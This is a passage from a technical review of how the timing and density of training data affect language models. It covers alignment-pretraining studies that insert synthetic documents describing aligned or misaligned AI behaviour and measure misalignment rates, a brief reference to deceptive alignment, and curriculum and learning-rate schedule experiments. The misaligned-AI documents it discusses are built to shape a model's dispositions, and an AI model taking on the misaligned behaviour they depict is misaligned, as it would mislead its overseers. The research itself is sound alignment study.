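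The midtraining arm has a longer lag even though both arms have documents in their last batch, because the learning rate is close to zero by then. On a cosine schedule that ends at zero, about 82% of the total learning rate falls in the first half of the stage. The midtraining arm therefore learned most of what it learned from its documents more than 25 billion tokens before the end, compared with half a billion for continued pretraining. To separate density from lag, a researcher could place the dense billion-token block early in midtraining and let the rest of midtraining follow it.

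The arms also differ in smaller ways. The continued-pretraining arm trained on 500 million extra tokens of replay and had a second learning-rate restart. It had also finished training on multiple-choice questions before it trained on the documents, whereas the midtraining arm trained on both together. Tice and colleagues report no arm that had the extra billion tokens without any alignment or misalignment documents, which would show the effect of the restart alone. The restart can't account for the main effect on the base models, though, because the aligned and misaligned versions had the same restart and moved in opposite directions.

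### What could put the midtraining arm last

Several explanations fit the rise of the throughout arm, but they make different predictions about the midtraining arm after post-training.

| Explanation, if it acted alone | Midtraining arm compared with throughout | Midtraining arm compared with continued pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Recency that fades | Level | Somewhat worse, by less than before |
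| Dose | Worse | Level |
| Early exposure that lasts | Worse | Level, or slightly better |
| Density | Level | Worse |
| Learning rate | Slightly worse | Level |
| Observed, aligned documents | 11 points worse | 9 points worse |

None of these factors alone would put the midtraining arm clearly behind both of the others. If only recency or density mattered, it should have tied with the throughout arm, because both used the same documents at the same density throughout midtraining. If only dose, early exposure or learning rate mattered, it should have roughly tied with the continued pretraining arm. So there must be at least two causes, unless one of the gaps is due to chance. The midtraining arm may have done worse than the throughout arm because it had a smaller dose or a later start, and worse than the continued pretraining arm because its documents were more thinly spread or further from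 the end of training.

The prediction that the recency gap should narrow is hard to check because the answer depends on how one measures the gap. The gap between midtraining and continued pretraining grew from 5 percentage points before post-training to 9 afterwards. But it shrank when measured in odds, since the odds of a misaligned answer were about seven times as high in the midtraining arm before post-training and less than twice as high afterwards. The comparison in points understates continued pretraining's early lead because its rate before post-training was 0.9%, which left almost no room for it to be lower.

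The contrast with the throughout arm is more surprising. That arm had five billion extra tokens of aligned documents in pretraining, but it scored slightly worse at the end of midtraining, at 9.2% against 6.0%. After post-training, it was 11 points better. If that difference is real, the early documents changed something that the test on the base model didn't detect. Path dependence could explain this, but so could the larger dose, if more tokens have a longer-lasting effect regardless of when the model sees them. An arm with all 5.5 billion tokens in midtraining, at a density of about 11%, would help distinguish these explanations.

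### The misaligned documents complicate the story

Dose and early exposure fit the throughout arm's results with aligned documents but not with misaligned ones. If they explained both, the misaligned throughout arm should have produced the most misaligned model after post-training. It ended at 26.9%, far below the 44.6% of the misaligned midtraining arm and also below the 34.9% of the baseline, which had no added documents.

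Models pretrained on 5 billion extra tokens about AI systems had a lower misalignment rate whether the systems described behaved well or badly, and the drop was larger when they behaved badly (18 points, against 11 when they behaved well). The idea that early stories give a model its lasting character can't explain this. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to undesirable behaviour may make that behaviour easier to target in post-training. On this view, the lasting effect of the early stories is familiarity with the subject.

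OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a similar pattern. OpenAI trained a model about the size of its o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens of Tice and colleagues' documents, with nothing else mixed in, and then gave it reasoning post-training without any safety data. On the multiple-choice questions, the aligned version still scored above the baseline and the misaligned version below it, but the gaps were smaller. In chat-based tests, both versions scored as well as the baseline or better, with little consistent difference between them. On agentic tasks, all three models had about the same average score. OpenAI tentatively suggests that documents of either kind make alignment failures more salient to the model. The experiment inserted the documents at only one point in training, so it provides no evidence about how stages compare.

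Comparing the aligned and misaligned versions of the same arm removes the effects of whatever the two share, such as subject matter, density and restarts. In the base models, the gap between the versions was 41.6 points for the throughout arm, 61.2 for midtraining and 72.6 for continued pretraining. After post-training, the gaps were 13.7, 20.4 and 30.5. By this measure, what the documents say about AI behaviour has the largest effect when they come last and the smallest when they are present from the start, both before and after 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. The order is the same under every system prompt and on the textbook questions.

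The latest arm kept 42% of its gap and the other two kept 33%, which is hard to explain by fading recency alone. Dose alone is also a poor explanation, since the arm with eleven times the documents has the smallest gap. A model already familiar with such documents may predict them well, so that further copies produce only small gradients, while the same text changes an unfamiliar model much more. This is a guess, and it would also have to explain why the misaligned throughout model became substantially less misaligned in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, while the density of misaligned documents stayed the same. The learning rate had just restarted, and the rest of the data had changed as well. Tice and colleagues looked for a configuration error but found no obvious one, and they have no clear explanation.

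### One run per arm

The study's error bars show how much a finished model's answers vary across eight ways of presenting each question (four wordings, each with the two options in both orders). With no system prompt, the standard errors for the aligned arms are 1.5 points (throughout), 2.0 (midtraining) and 0.7 (continued pretraining). The throughout arm's 2-point lead is unconvincing even by this measure, but the midtraining arm's deficit is well outside the range of error.

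Each arm is a single training run, so the error bars don't include variation between random seeds. A full run took about 20,000 GPU-hours. Tice and colleagues cite research in which training was surprisingly stable across seeds. This is somewhat reassuring, but the research doesn't directly cover the misalignment rates of post-trained models.

The problem is worst for the throughout arms. The unfiltered baseline reuses a checkpoint from an earlier project, and the midtraining and continued-pretraining arms build on it, but the researchers pretrained the throughout models from scratch with the data shuffled into a different order. Their aligned throughout model scored 74% on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, against 83% to 85% for the baseline and the two late aligned arms. They name the reshuffling as a possible reason for such fluctuations. If the new runs happened to respond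 better to post-training, that could help explain why both throughout arms did unexpectedly well. An obvious check would be to pretrain a second baseline from scratch without the added documents.

The project's earlier results are a reason for care in comparing the aligned arms. In December 2025 the researchers posted an earlier version, also called *Alignment Pretraining*, in which synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining. Its aligned model, trained on filtered data, had a misalignment rate of 35% after post-training with no system prompt. The corresponding arm in the 2026 paper had a rate of 20.4%. This difference is larger than the gaps between the aligned arms, although it doesn't measure chance variation because the setups may not be identical.

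The December post also reported that harmless further fine-tuning moved models back towards the rates they had before post-training. When the researchers repeated the test with much more data, the trend disappeared, and they added a note saying they had been "mostly reading tea leaves". In the 2026 version, the models' rates after 728 million tokens of multiple-choice and Python training were roughly the same as just after post-training.

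### Whether late effects fade depends on what follows

In other work, the effects of such documents have faded much faster. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, report that the advantage from their document-based training on values disappeared after 5,000 samples of unrelated instruction tuning. By contrast, Tice and colleagues' aligned arms still ended 11 to 22 points below the baseline after training on over 2 million conversations. The effects evidently don't fade at a fixed rate, so one can't correct a comparison of stages by subtracting a standard amount of fading.

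Later data that bears directly on the tested behaviour can matter far more than the dose of alignment documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters on documents about an invented world of trading ships, in which a dispatcher either follows a charter of rules or maximises profit. They mixed the documents half and half with replay, the same density as in Tice and colleagues' continued-pretraining arm. They then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice, and tested them on cases where the motives conflict.

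After 190 million tokens of charter documents, the largest model chose the charter's option 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Across model sizes, changing the fine-tuning examples affected behaviour more than even large changes in the midtraining dose. Recency does not explain all of this, because the fine-tuning examples also show the exact task in the exact format of the test. Still, the result qualifies the durability of Tice and colleagues' effects, because their post-training data had little to do with the choices in the test and so did not include the kind of later data that overrode the charter.

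### Why late insertion can work either way

Tice and colleagues conclude that developers can add alignment documents late and still get most of the benefit. With no system prompt, adding the documents throughout lowered misalignment by 21.7 points relative to the post-trained baseline, and adding them in continued pretraining lowered it by 19.7. Continued pretraining, a late stage with a high density of these documents, therefore gave about 91% of the benefit with at most a ninth of the documents. Midtraining alone gave 49% with no system prompt and between 69% and 81% with the other system prompts. The conclusion is therefore better supported for continued pretraining than for midtraining, although Tice and colleagues apply it to midtraining when they summarize their findings.

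In response to the result, Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the study, is moving away from full pretraining runs. It is doing so because midtraining "can do the job" and allows work on larger existing models, and because AI companies advised it that a midtraining step is easier to adopt. These reasons are sensible regardless of why late insertion works.

Suppose first that training isn't path dependent, and that more documents help with steeply diminishing returns. Then 500 million tokens would achieve nearly as much as 5.5 billion wherever they came in the run, so inserting them late would work. Results from the base models give this some support, since their rates settled near the final values relatively early in midtraining, long before the documents ran out.

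Now suppose that training is strongly path dependent. Early documents might shape how a model represents AI systems in general, while a dense block of documents at the end might add a strong habit to an otherwise unchanged model. Both models could still pick the misaligned option about 14% of the time after the same post-training. They might behave differently only in a longer or more hostile later stage, such as extensive reinforcement learning. OpenAI mentions that the effects of earlier insertion might last better through such training, but did not test this. A developer whose later stages resemble those of Tice and colleagues could add the documents late whether or not training is strongly path dependent.

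## Sorting the same data in opposite orders under different learning-rate schedules

Researchers can give every arm of an experiment the same training data by fixing the documents in advance and changing only their order. Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, did this with ordinary web text sorted by quality. The study does not involve safety data, but it shows how much the learning-rate schedule can change the outcome when every arm trains on the same documents.

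### Three orders and three schedules

The models had 1.5 billion parameters and trained on 30 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, an open collection of filtered web pages. Each page came with a small classifier's score for how closely it resembled instruction-following data and popular posts from a forum for simple explanations. Ascending runs ordered the pages from lowest to highest score, descending runs ordered them from highest to lowest, and uniform runs shuffled them. The peak learning rate was 0.003 in every run. The constant schedule kept the rate there, while the cosine and WSD schedules lowered it to 0.00001.

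The best tenth of the pages fills the last 3 billion tokens of an ascending run and the first 3 billion of a descending one. In a uniform run, it makes up about a tenth of every batch. All three runs therefore train on the same amount of the best data, but they differ in how concentrated that data is and how long before the end of training the model sees it. If the learning rate falls during training, the runs also differ in the learning rate at which the model trains on the best pages.

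Luo and colleagues measured loss on 100,000 held-out, high-scoring pages and plotted the results without tabulating them. At a constant learning rate, ascending order reached a clearly lower loss than uniform order, while the loss in the descending run drifted upwards. Most of the ascending advantage disappeared under WSD, and the curriculum (the sorted order) did worse still under cosine. Average scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks show a slightly different pattern.

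| Schedule | Ascending | Uniform | Descending | Ascending minus uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 49.37 | 47.80 | 45.79 | +1.57 |
| Cosine | 49.73 | 49.13 | 47.63 | +0.60 |
| WSD | 50.34 | 50.56 | – | −0.22 |

Here the ascending model's advantage over the uniform model holds up better under cosine than under WSD, but the difference is small enough to be noise. The ARC-Challenge scores are consistent with a test of 299 questions, of which the ascending model got ten fewer right than the uniform model under WSD. Without that test, the ascending model is slightly ahead under WSD. The larger gain at a constant learning rate comes entirely from the two ARC tests, and the ascending model is slightly worse on average on the other six benchmarks.

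The loss measurement favours ascending order because the test pages resemble the pages that an ascending run ends on. Luo and colleagues attribute the descending run's rising loss to its data becoming less like the test pages. They also repeated the experiment with a different quality score, PreSelect, while still testing on pages with high DCLM scores. The ascending run then finished with a higher loss than the uniform run, even at a constant learning rate. This suggests that much of the original advantage was a recency effect, caused by ending on text like the test set.

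### The learning rate as a weight on each page

Luo and colleagues explain the schedule's effect by treating the learning rate as an implicit importance weight. They split each gradient into a signal, which points towards steady improvement, and noise, which depends on the pages that happen to be in the batch. Lowering the learning rate shrinks the noise, but it shrinks the signal by the same factor. A page trained on at 1% of the peak rate moves the model about 1% as far as it would at the peak. In ascending order of quality, the best pages come last, when the learning rate is lowest.

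The learning rate when a page is trained on only partly determines its influence on the finished model, though. *Straight to Zero*, a study of learning-rate schedules, interprets the AdamW optimiser as an exponential moving average of weight updates. Older updates gradually fade because AdamW applies weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Luo and colleagues set the weight decay to 0.1, so at the peak rate each step removes 0.1 × 0.003, or 0.03%, of every weight. With batches of about 2.1 million tokens, their run takes roughly 14,300 steps. At a constant peak rate, an update from the start therefore keeps only about 1.4% of its size by the end.

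The next table combines the two factors. It gives the average learning rate in each of three parts of the run, as a share of the peak, and then what remains after weight decay. The calculation leaves out warmup and assumes a WSD schedule with a square-root cooldown over the last 18% of training, the shape Luo and colleagues used.

| Part of the run | Constant | WSD | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tenth | 100% → 1.7% | 100% → 2.9% | 99% → 14% |
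| Middle tenth | 100% → 12% | 100% → 20% | 50% → 34% |
| Last tenth | 100% → 81% | 16% → 15% | 1.1% → 1.1% |

By this rough estimate, text in the last tenth of a run with a constant learning rate has almost fifty times the influence of text in the first tenth. An ascending run is therefore close to a run with a larger share of good pages. It would beat a uniform run, and a uniform run would beat a descending one, even if order had no effect beyond the fading of earlier updates.

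The cosine result is harder to explain this way. Cosine gives the best tenth of the pages about thirteen times more influence when they come first than when they come last, and averaged over the whole run it slightly favours early text. Ascending order should therefore have lost to descending order, but it won by 2.1 benchmark points, so the schedule can't be the reason. Ordinary forgetting could be, since it can work much faster than weight decay. A model may also learn more from a good page after it has learned from other pages.

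### How much decay cancels the advantage

To see how the advantage depends on the cooldown, Luo and colleagues varied the WSD schedule in two ways and ran both uniform and ascending order each time. In one set of runs, the cooldown took up 0%, 6%, 18% or 37% of training. In the other, its length was fixed and the final learning rate was 0.00001, 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003 (no decay). The gap in loss between the two orders shrank almost to nothing as the cooldown grew longer or ended at a lower rate.

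The paper's title is only partly right to describe this as wasting the best data. Compared with a constant rate, the WSD cooldown raised the ascending model's benchmark average by about 1 point and the uniform model's by nearly 3. The gap closed because the uniform model improved more. One possible reason is that learning-rate decay and clean data both reduce noise, so a cooldown has less noise to remove from a run that ends on clean pages.

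That explains why a lower final learning rate would help the ascending model less, but not why it would harm the model, as a finer sweep of the final rate found. Uniform order did best with a final rate near 0.00001, while ascending order did best near 0.001, a third of the peak, and did worse below that. With each order at its own best setting, ascending order won. So a schedule tuned on shuffled data puts sorted data at a disadvantage, and using the same schedule for both orders doesn't make the comparison fair.

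Earlier researchers had proposed data folding, which splits the corpus into consecutive parts and sorts each part separately, so that some of the best pages come up early. With three parts and a cosine schedule, folded ascending order had a lower loss than plain ascending order, but uniform order had a lower loss than both. With a constant learning rate, plain ascending order was best.

The paper also has a small mathematical model of the trade-off. It has two weights and M data points. Along one direction, the points approach the correct answer at an even pace from a distance L, so that the best points lie closest to it. In the other direction, each point has random noise of up to L. The model trains on the points from worst to best and uses a cooldown of T steps, shaped so that the final weights are close to a plain average of the last T points. Up to constant factors, the expected loss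 is

L² (T²/M² + 1/T)

The first term grows with T because a longer cooldown averages in older and worse points, while the second shrinks because a longer average cancels more noise. The best T is proportional to M^(2/3), so it takes up a smaller share of a longer run. With a million points, a 10% cooldown gives a loss of about 0.01 L², roughly fifty times the loss of about 0.0002 L² from a 1% cooldown.

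This model reproduces the conflict between sorting and decay. Its loss has only one minimum, so the order of the data can't lead the weights to a different one. The pattern in the language models is therefore what one would expect from training that isn't path dependent in the sense that matters for alignment.

### Averaging checkpoints in place of a cooldown

If the cooldown helps by reducing noise, averaging checkpoints can replace it. Luo and colleagues kept the learning rate constant to the end, saved six late checkpoints and averaged their weights. Averaging partly cancels the random jitter in the checkpoints, while the optimiser still takes full-size steps on the best pages.

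| Treatment of the last stretch | Ascending | Uniform | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, no averaging | 49.37 | 47.80 | +1.57 |
| Constant rate, plain average of six checkpoints | 50.94 | 50.10 | +0.84 |
| WSD cooldown, no averaging | 50.34 | 50.56 | −0.22 |

The best results came from combining ascending order, a moderate cooldown and averaging, which raised the benchmark average by 1.64 percentage points over shuffled data with standard decay. Because this recipe changes the order, the final learning rate and the averaging together, the gain can't be attributed to order alone.

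Averaging doesn't give every page equal influence either. Call the six checkpoints M1 to M6, and let u2 be the total movement of the weights from M1 to M2, u3 the movement from M2 to M3, and so on. Each movement is present only in the checkpoints that come after it, so the plain average is

M1 + (5/6)u2 + (4/6)u3 + (3/6)u4 + (2/6)u5 + (1/6)u6

Averaging reduces the parameter change from the last and best pages to a sixth of its size in the finished model. Luo and colleagues' derivation implies that this is a linear cooldown applied after the fact, which may be why averaging also cut the advantage of ascending order by almost half. It isn't an exact equivalent, because each gradient in the run still came from a model that had taken full steps up to that point. Giving the later checkpoints more influence would restore some of the last pages' effect, but less noise would cancel. No averaging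 formula changes how long before the end each run saw the best pages. The ascending run still ends on them, while the uniform run trained on half of them more than 15 billion tokens earlier.

*WSM* (Tian and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea by merging checkpoints instead of decaying the learning rate during a final stage on high-quality data. It scored 3.5 points higher than WSD on a maths benchmark and 5.5 points higher on a broad knowledge test. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead cuts the batch size when the better data arrives, so that the model takes more steps on that data, and raises it again near the end to suppress noise. Batch size is therefore another setting that can change how much a given token counts in a stage-order experiment.

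One comparison in Luo and colleagues' paper comes closer to a test of path dependence. It used 29 billion tokens of less filtered web text followed by 5 billion from DCLM. With a constant learning rate and averaging, sorting only the second part gave a score of 47.45, and sorting each part separately gave 48.69. Both arms ended with the same 5 billion tokens in ascending order, so the gap comes from the order of the first 29 billion unless it is chance. But 5 billion tokens is a short lag. With the batch size and weight decay of the main runs, an update from just before the switch would still have about half its size at the end of training. With a WSD cooldown and no averaging, the same two arms scored 47.57 and 47.49, so the gap was absent.

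### Earlier null results

Before this work, researchers who sorted pretraining data by quality had mostly found little benefit. Luo and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wettig and colleagues, in which ascending order improved results by 0.6% and descending order by 0.5%. Such results are weaker evidence that order doesn't matter than they seem, because the studies typically used cosine schedules with peak rates of around 0.0001, a thirtieth of Luo and colleagues' peak. The pure order effect in the two-batch swap scales with the square of the learning rate, so it is hard to detect at low rates. Cosine decay also shrinks the updates from later data, which can cancel the effect of recency.

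The null results show that sorting brings little practical benefit under those settings. They can't show that order has no effect, and they aren't evidence of a hidden one. In Luo and colleagues' own test with 0.5-billion-parameter models, the average scores for uniform, sorted and folded data were 38.75, 38.99 and 39.22 at a peak learning rate of 0.0001, and 45.13, 45.20 and 44.77 at 0.003. Raising the learning rate increased the scores by about 6 points, while changing the order moved them by less than half a point at either rate, so a higher rate doesn't always reveal a benefit from sorting.

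A positive result can also depend on the schedule. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes runs that raised the share of curated data in the last 10% of training. This gave the best score under WSD but slightly lowered the score under cosine, perhaps because the learning rate at the end of the cosine schedule was too low for the model to adapt. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, Zhang, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) found that easy-to-hard orders mainly speed up early and middle training, reaching baseline performance in 18% to 45% fewer steps. They also report lasting gains of up to 3.5% when training starts with ordered data and then switches to random sampling. These gains are more interesting for path dependence than a lead at the end of a sorted run, because the ordered data is no longer the most recent.

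In *Puro-2B*, a larger follow-up, Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that sorting can still help when the learning rate decays. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 439 billion tokens, then compared ways to order 960 billion more, sorting within each source and keeping the mixture of sources roughly constant. By their fitted curve, a uniform run would have needed 1.65 times the budget to match the sorted run's score with an ordinary cooldown. Holding the rate constant near the end and averaging six checkpoints raised this to 2.40 times.

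The averaged model also stayed ahead of the uniform one after identical fine-tuning, including in repeated runs on maths. Besides the order of their data, the two models differed in their learning rates late in training, and only one used averaging. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* reports that models pretrained at a constant rate did better after fine-tuning than models with a cooldown, at both 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The schedule could therefore account for part of the averaged model's lead after fine-tuning.

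### Different orders, the same broad phases

Final scores don't show whether models develop differently when trained on the same data in different orders. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining: An Analysis of Learning Dynamics* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2026) examined how models changed during training. The study trained models with 14 million to 410 million parameters on 300 billion tokens, using the same text samples and training settings for every order. The samples were either in random order or sorted by the age at which people learn the words, by word frequency, or by the variety of verbs.

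For each checkpoint of the 14-million-parameter runs, the researchers computed 14 statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which treats a run as moving through a small number of unobserved states, and used it to infer from these statistics when each run changed state. A single model with five states fitted all four orders. The runs shared the same pattern of transitions but stayed in each state for different lengths of time. For example, the frequency order spent longer in one state, while the other two sorted orders spent longer in a later one.

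This counts against a strong version of path dependence, in which a change of order sends training through stages that other runs never enter. It is much weaker evidence about whether the finished models behave alike. In Hebbar and Hubinger's example, a model develops either corrigibility or deceptive alignment. The two possible models need to differ in only one feature, so their weight statistics could be nearly identical throughout training. Every run also used the same learning-rate schedule, so the shared phases may partly reflect the schedule and the amount of training, whose effects would look the same under any order.

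In the same experiments, comparing only five states can miss large differences between orders. In random-order models of up to 160 million parameters, the output layer degenerated late in training and the loss rose again. The sorted runs had no such late spike. The orders also differed widely on individual grammar tests. On one type of question construction, the verb-variety order beat random order by 12, 19 and 14 points in the three smallest models, but by only 1 point at 160 million parameters, and it did slightly worse than random order at 410 million.

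Some of these differences may be recency effects. Sorting by word frequency puts more computer code early and more general web text late, so the order also changes which subjects the model trains on last and at what learning rate. When Elgaar and Amiri reversed the verb-variety order in a 31-million-parameter model, it lost the accuracy advantage that the ascending order had late in training. The direction clearly mattered in that run, but reversing it also changed each sample's lag and the learning rate applied to it.

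## A fixed token budget whose best placement depends on the learning rate

Sorting a corpus moves every page at once, so it is simpler to move only one kind of data. Suppose a developer has a few billion tokens of maths text and far more ordinary web text. The developer can train on the maths alone at the end, or start using it earlier, mixed with web text. Both plans use the same amount of maths text and computation, but which one works better depends on the learning-rate schedule.

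### Mixing web text into the final stage

In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, Kotha and Liang (2026) trained models of 150 million parameters on about 4 billion tokens, nearly all web text. In each experiment, 4 million distinct tokens came from a target domain, which was maths, code or instruction following. They judged each model by its loss on held-out text from that domain. They repeated the target tokens up to 32 times in one setting and 64 in another, because the loss began to rise with more repetition.

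Developers usually add replay to prevent forgetting, but Kotha and Liang found that it also improved performance on the target domain. This is surprising because replay makes the training text less like the test text. Replay lengthened the final stage, so they shortened the web-only stage to keep the total number of steps fixed.

They report the gains as data efficiency. To measure it, they trained reference models with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 million distinct target tokens mixed evenly through the run. They then fitted a curve, L = aD^b + c, that predicts the loss L from the number of target tokens D. Inverting this curve converts any model's loss into the number of target tokens the reference recipe would need to match it. If one strategy's loss corresponds to 8 million tokens and another's to 16 million, the second is twice as data-efficient.

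The table gives the best data efficiency in each case, relative to a baseline that saves all the target data for the end and uses no replay.

| Target domain | Replay in fine-tuning | Replay in midtraining | Midtraining, with replay and earlier target data both allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.09× | 1.53× | 1.53× |
| Maths | 1.49× | 1.85× | 2.49× |
| Instruction following | 1.87× | 2.06× | 4.80× |

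Moving some of the target data into the first stage helped further with maths and instructions but not with code. It also made replay less important. When the first stage contained three quarters of the code data, adding replay to the second stage no longer helped.

### Replay can also raise the learning rate

The fine-tuning and midtraining baselines use different learning-rate schedules. In fine-tuning, each stage has its own cosine schedule and starts with a fresh optimiser. Kotha and Liang chose a peak rate of 0.001 for the first stage because it gave the lowest loss on web text, and they tuned the second stage's rate for the target domain. When replay lengthens the second stage, its cosine schedule stretches to match, so the average rate on the target data stays at about half the peak. A higher average rate is therefore unlikely to explain the gains from replay in fine-tuning.

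In midtraining, a single WSD schedule covered both stages. Kotha and Liang tried peak learning rates of 0.001, 0.003 and 0.01 and chose 0.003. They found that a cooldown over the last 5% to 10% of the run worked best, and used 10% throughout. With 32 passes and no replay, the target data fills only about the last 3% of the run, well inside the cooldown, where the learning rate averages about 16% of its peak. If replay makes up 75% of the final stage, that stage fills the last 12.5% of the run and the average rises to 60%. Replay therefore nearly quadruples the average learning rate on the target data, which could account for part of the gain.

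The schedule had a much larger effect than replay. With all the maths data at the end, cooling down the learning rate over the last tenth of training gave 28 times the data efficiency of cooling it down over nearly the whole run. That figure is uncertain because the reference curve covers only a sixteenfold range, from 4 to 64 million tokens, so at least one of the two models must lie outside it. Kotha and Liang also mention that in earlier trials with a cosine schedule, saving the target data for the end was worse than spreading it evenly.

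Heavy repetition could also explain some of the benefit of replay. Kotha and Liang suggest that a model overfits when it trains repeatedly on a small dataset, and that replay counteracts this. They also saw loss jump at the start of fine-tuning, and suggest that replay makes the change of data less abrupt or gives the model more steps to recover. We can learn little from either explanation about a developer with enough special data to use each document once.

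### One maths budget under three schedules

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes a larger test of more than 250 runs, in which the models went through the maths data at most once. The runs used two kinds of model. One was a dense model with 630 million parameters, pretrained on 200 billion tokens of web text. The other was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. It had 3 billion parameters in total and was first trained on 40 billion tokens of web text.

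Each comparison started from a finished pretraining checkpoint and continued for a fixed number of steps. The dense model trained for another 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 47.75% were maths. The mixture-of-experts model trained for another 4 or 10 billion tokens. Both models had been pretrained at a constant learning rate, so no arm had already been through a cooldown.

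The researchers describe the placement of the maths by a function γ(t), the density of the maths at step t. If the continued run has T steps and maths makes up a fraction α of all its tokens, then

∫₀ᵀ γ(t) dt = αT

The area under the curve is thus the dose, measured in full batches. The researchers kept this area fixed and varied the shape of the curve in two ways. In the two-stage family, the density jumps from zero to a final value, γ_end, and stays there. In the other family, it rises from zero to γ_end in a straight line. The maths must start at these times to give the right dose:

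- Jump: T(1 − α/γ_end)
- Gradual rise: T(1 − 2α/γ_end)

With a 10% budget, for example, a jump to pure maths starts 1,000 steps before the end, while a jump to 20% maths starts 5,000 steps before it. A gradual rise to pure maths has to start 2,000 steps before the end because, on average, half the data during the rise is maths.

The researchers combined these data schedules with three learning-rate schedules. The first keeps the rate constant. Full-length decay lowers it linearly over the whole continued run, to a fiftieth of its peak. Matched decay keeps the rate at its peak until the maths data is introduced, then lowers it to the same end value.

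### The ranking reverses

The effect is clearest in the mixture-of-experts model with 4 billion tokens of continued training, a quarter of them maths. The table compares the final loss on held-out maths when the maths tokens are spread evenly through the run and when they all come in the final quarter. The loss was 2.163 before continued training.

| Learning rate | 25% maths throughout | Pure maths in the last quarter |
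|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1.637 | 1.618 |
| Full-length decay | 1.635 | 1.734 |

At a constant learning rate, saving the maths data for the end gives a loss 0.019 lower than mixing it in evenly. When the learning rate decays over the full run, the even mixture gives the lower loss, by 0.099. All four runs use the same amount of maths data, the same data sources and the same starting checkpoint, so changing the learning-rate schedule is enough to reverse the result. The same reversal appears in runs from two earlier checkpoints.

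The even mixture does about equally well under both schedules. Nearly all of the change comes from the pure-maths arm. Under full-length decay, this arm trains on its maths at an average of 14% of the peak learning rate, so its loss improves by about a fifth less than it does at a constant rate.

The dense model followed the same pattern. The next table gives the lowest loss the researchers found with a jump to a fixed mixture, and in brackets the final density that produced it.

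| Maths budget | Constant | Full-length decay | Matched decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.542 (100%) | 1.611 (20%) | 1.539 (100%) |
| 25% | 1.472 (100%) | 1.502 (40%) | 1.448 (100%) |
| 47.75% | 1.422 (100%) | 1.419 (70%) | 1.383 (100%) |

Under full-length decay, the best arm always mixed in web text, as Kotha and Liang's results suggest. Under the other two schedules, pure maths at the end always did best. A researcher who used only full-length decay would have recommended replay, even though the best diluted arm at the 10% budget did clearly worse than pure late maths at a constant rate.

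Learning rate explains the direction of the reversal, but not every detail. With a 10% budget and full-length decay, the average learning rate over the maths tokens is 7% of the peak if all the maths comes at the end, 27% at a density of 20%, and 51% if the maths is mixed evenly throughout. The corresponding losses are 1.679, 1.611 and 1.620. Going from 20% density to the even mixture nearly doubles the learning rate on the maths but slightly raises the loss. Some other factor must favour later or denser maths strongly enough to offset the benefit of the higher rate.

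These differences look too large to be chance variation from the choice of training examples. The researchers repeated six configurations with different maths and web text or a different order, and the final losses within each group of three runs differed by less than 0.005. But all the repeats started from the same pretraining checkpoint, so they don't show how much results vary between independently pretrained models.

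The gradual rise complicates any simple rule about early or late data. When both shapes ended at pure maths, the gradual rise gave a lower loss under full-length decay, and the jump gave a lower loss under matched decay. But the gradual rise also brought the maths in earlier. When each shape used its best final density, the jump gave a lower loss under full-length decay too.

The mixture-of-experts model was also less consistent under matched decay. With 4 billion tokens of continued training, its best final density was 50%, not 100%, and with 10 billion tokens density made little difference. A sudden switch to pure maths briefly sent too many tokens to a few of the experts, and a gradual rise largely avoided this. This overload may be one reason the model behaved differently, but the researchers didn't establish that it affects the final loss.

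### Fitting the cooldown to the data

Matched decay isn't necessarily the best schedule for either arm, though it seems fair because each arm trains on its maths over the same range of learning rates. To find a better schedule, the researchers held the data schedule fixed and varied the length of the cooldown in 19 sweeps. These covered both models, both shapes, several budgets and, in two cases, Python code in place of maths.

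In every sweep, the best cooldown tested started well after the special data entered. It covered the last 10% to 40% of the special-data window, which runs from the first special token to the end of training. For the dense model, the best length was 40% of the window when the special data entered with a jump and 20% when it rose gradually. For the mixture-of-experts model, the best lengths were 20% and 10%. A gradual rise needs a window twice as long to deliver the same amount of special data, so for each model the best number of cooldown steps was roughly the same either way.

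A cooldown over the last 40% of the window gave a sizeable gain when the dense model jumped to pure maths with a 10% budget. The loss was 1.516, compared with 1.542 at a constant rate and 1.539 with matched decay. Starting the cooldown slightly before the maths entered raised the loss to 1.551, and full-length decay raised it to 1.679. The researchers tested only a few lengths per sweep, so the exact optimum may lie between them. For the two earlier mixture-of-experts checkpoints, they tried only 20% and 40% cooldowns besides the three standard schedules.

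The next table uses the sweeps to compare data schedules, each with its own best cooldown, for the dense model with a jump and the 47.75% budget.

| Final density | Steps with maths | Constant | Matched decay | Cooldown over last 40% of the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7,958 | 1.467 | 1.413 | 1.404 |
| 80% | 5,969 | 1.441 | 1.396 | 1.383 |
| 100% | 4,775 | 1.422 | 1.383 | 1.369 |

In each column, all three arms have the same dose and nearly the same average learning rate on the maths. Maths that comes later and is denser always does better, so diluted maths loses the advantage it had under full-length decay once the schedule follows the data. As with sorted data, giving every arm the same standard schedule can itself favour one position.

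At a constant learning rate or with matched decay, the arms with lower maths loss usually did worse on web text. Under full-length decay, diluting the maths tended to improve both, so a developer using that schedule wouldn't notice the trade-off.

### A model with noise and a limited number of updates

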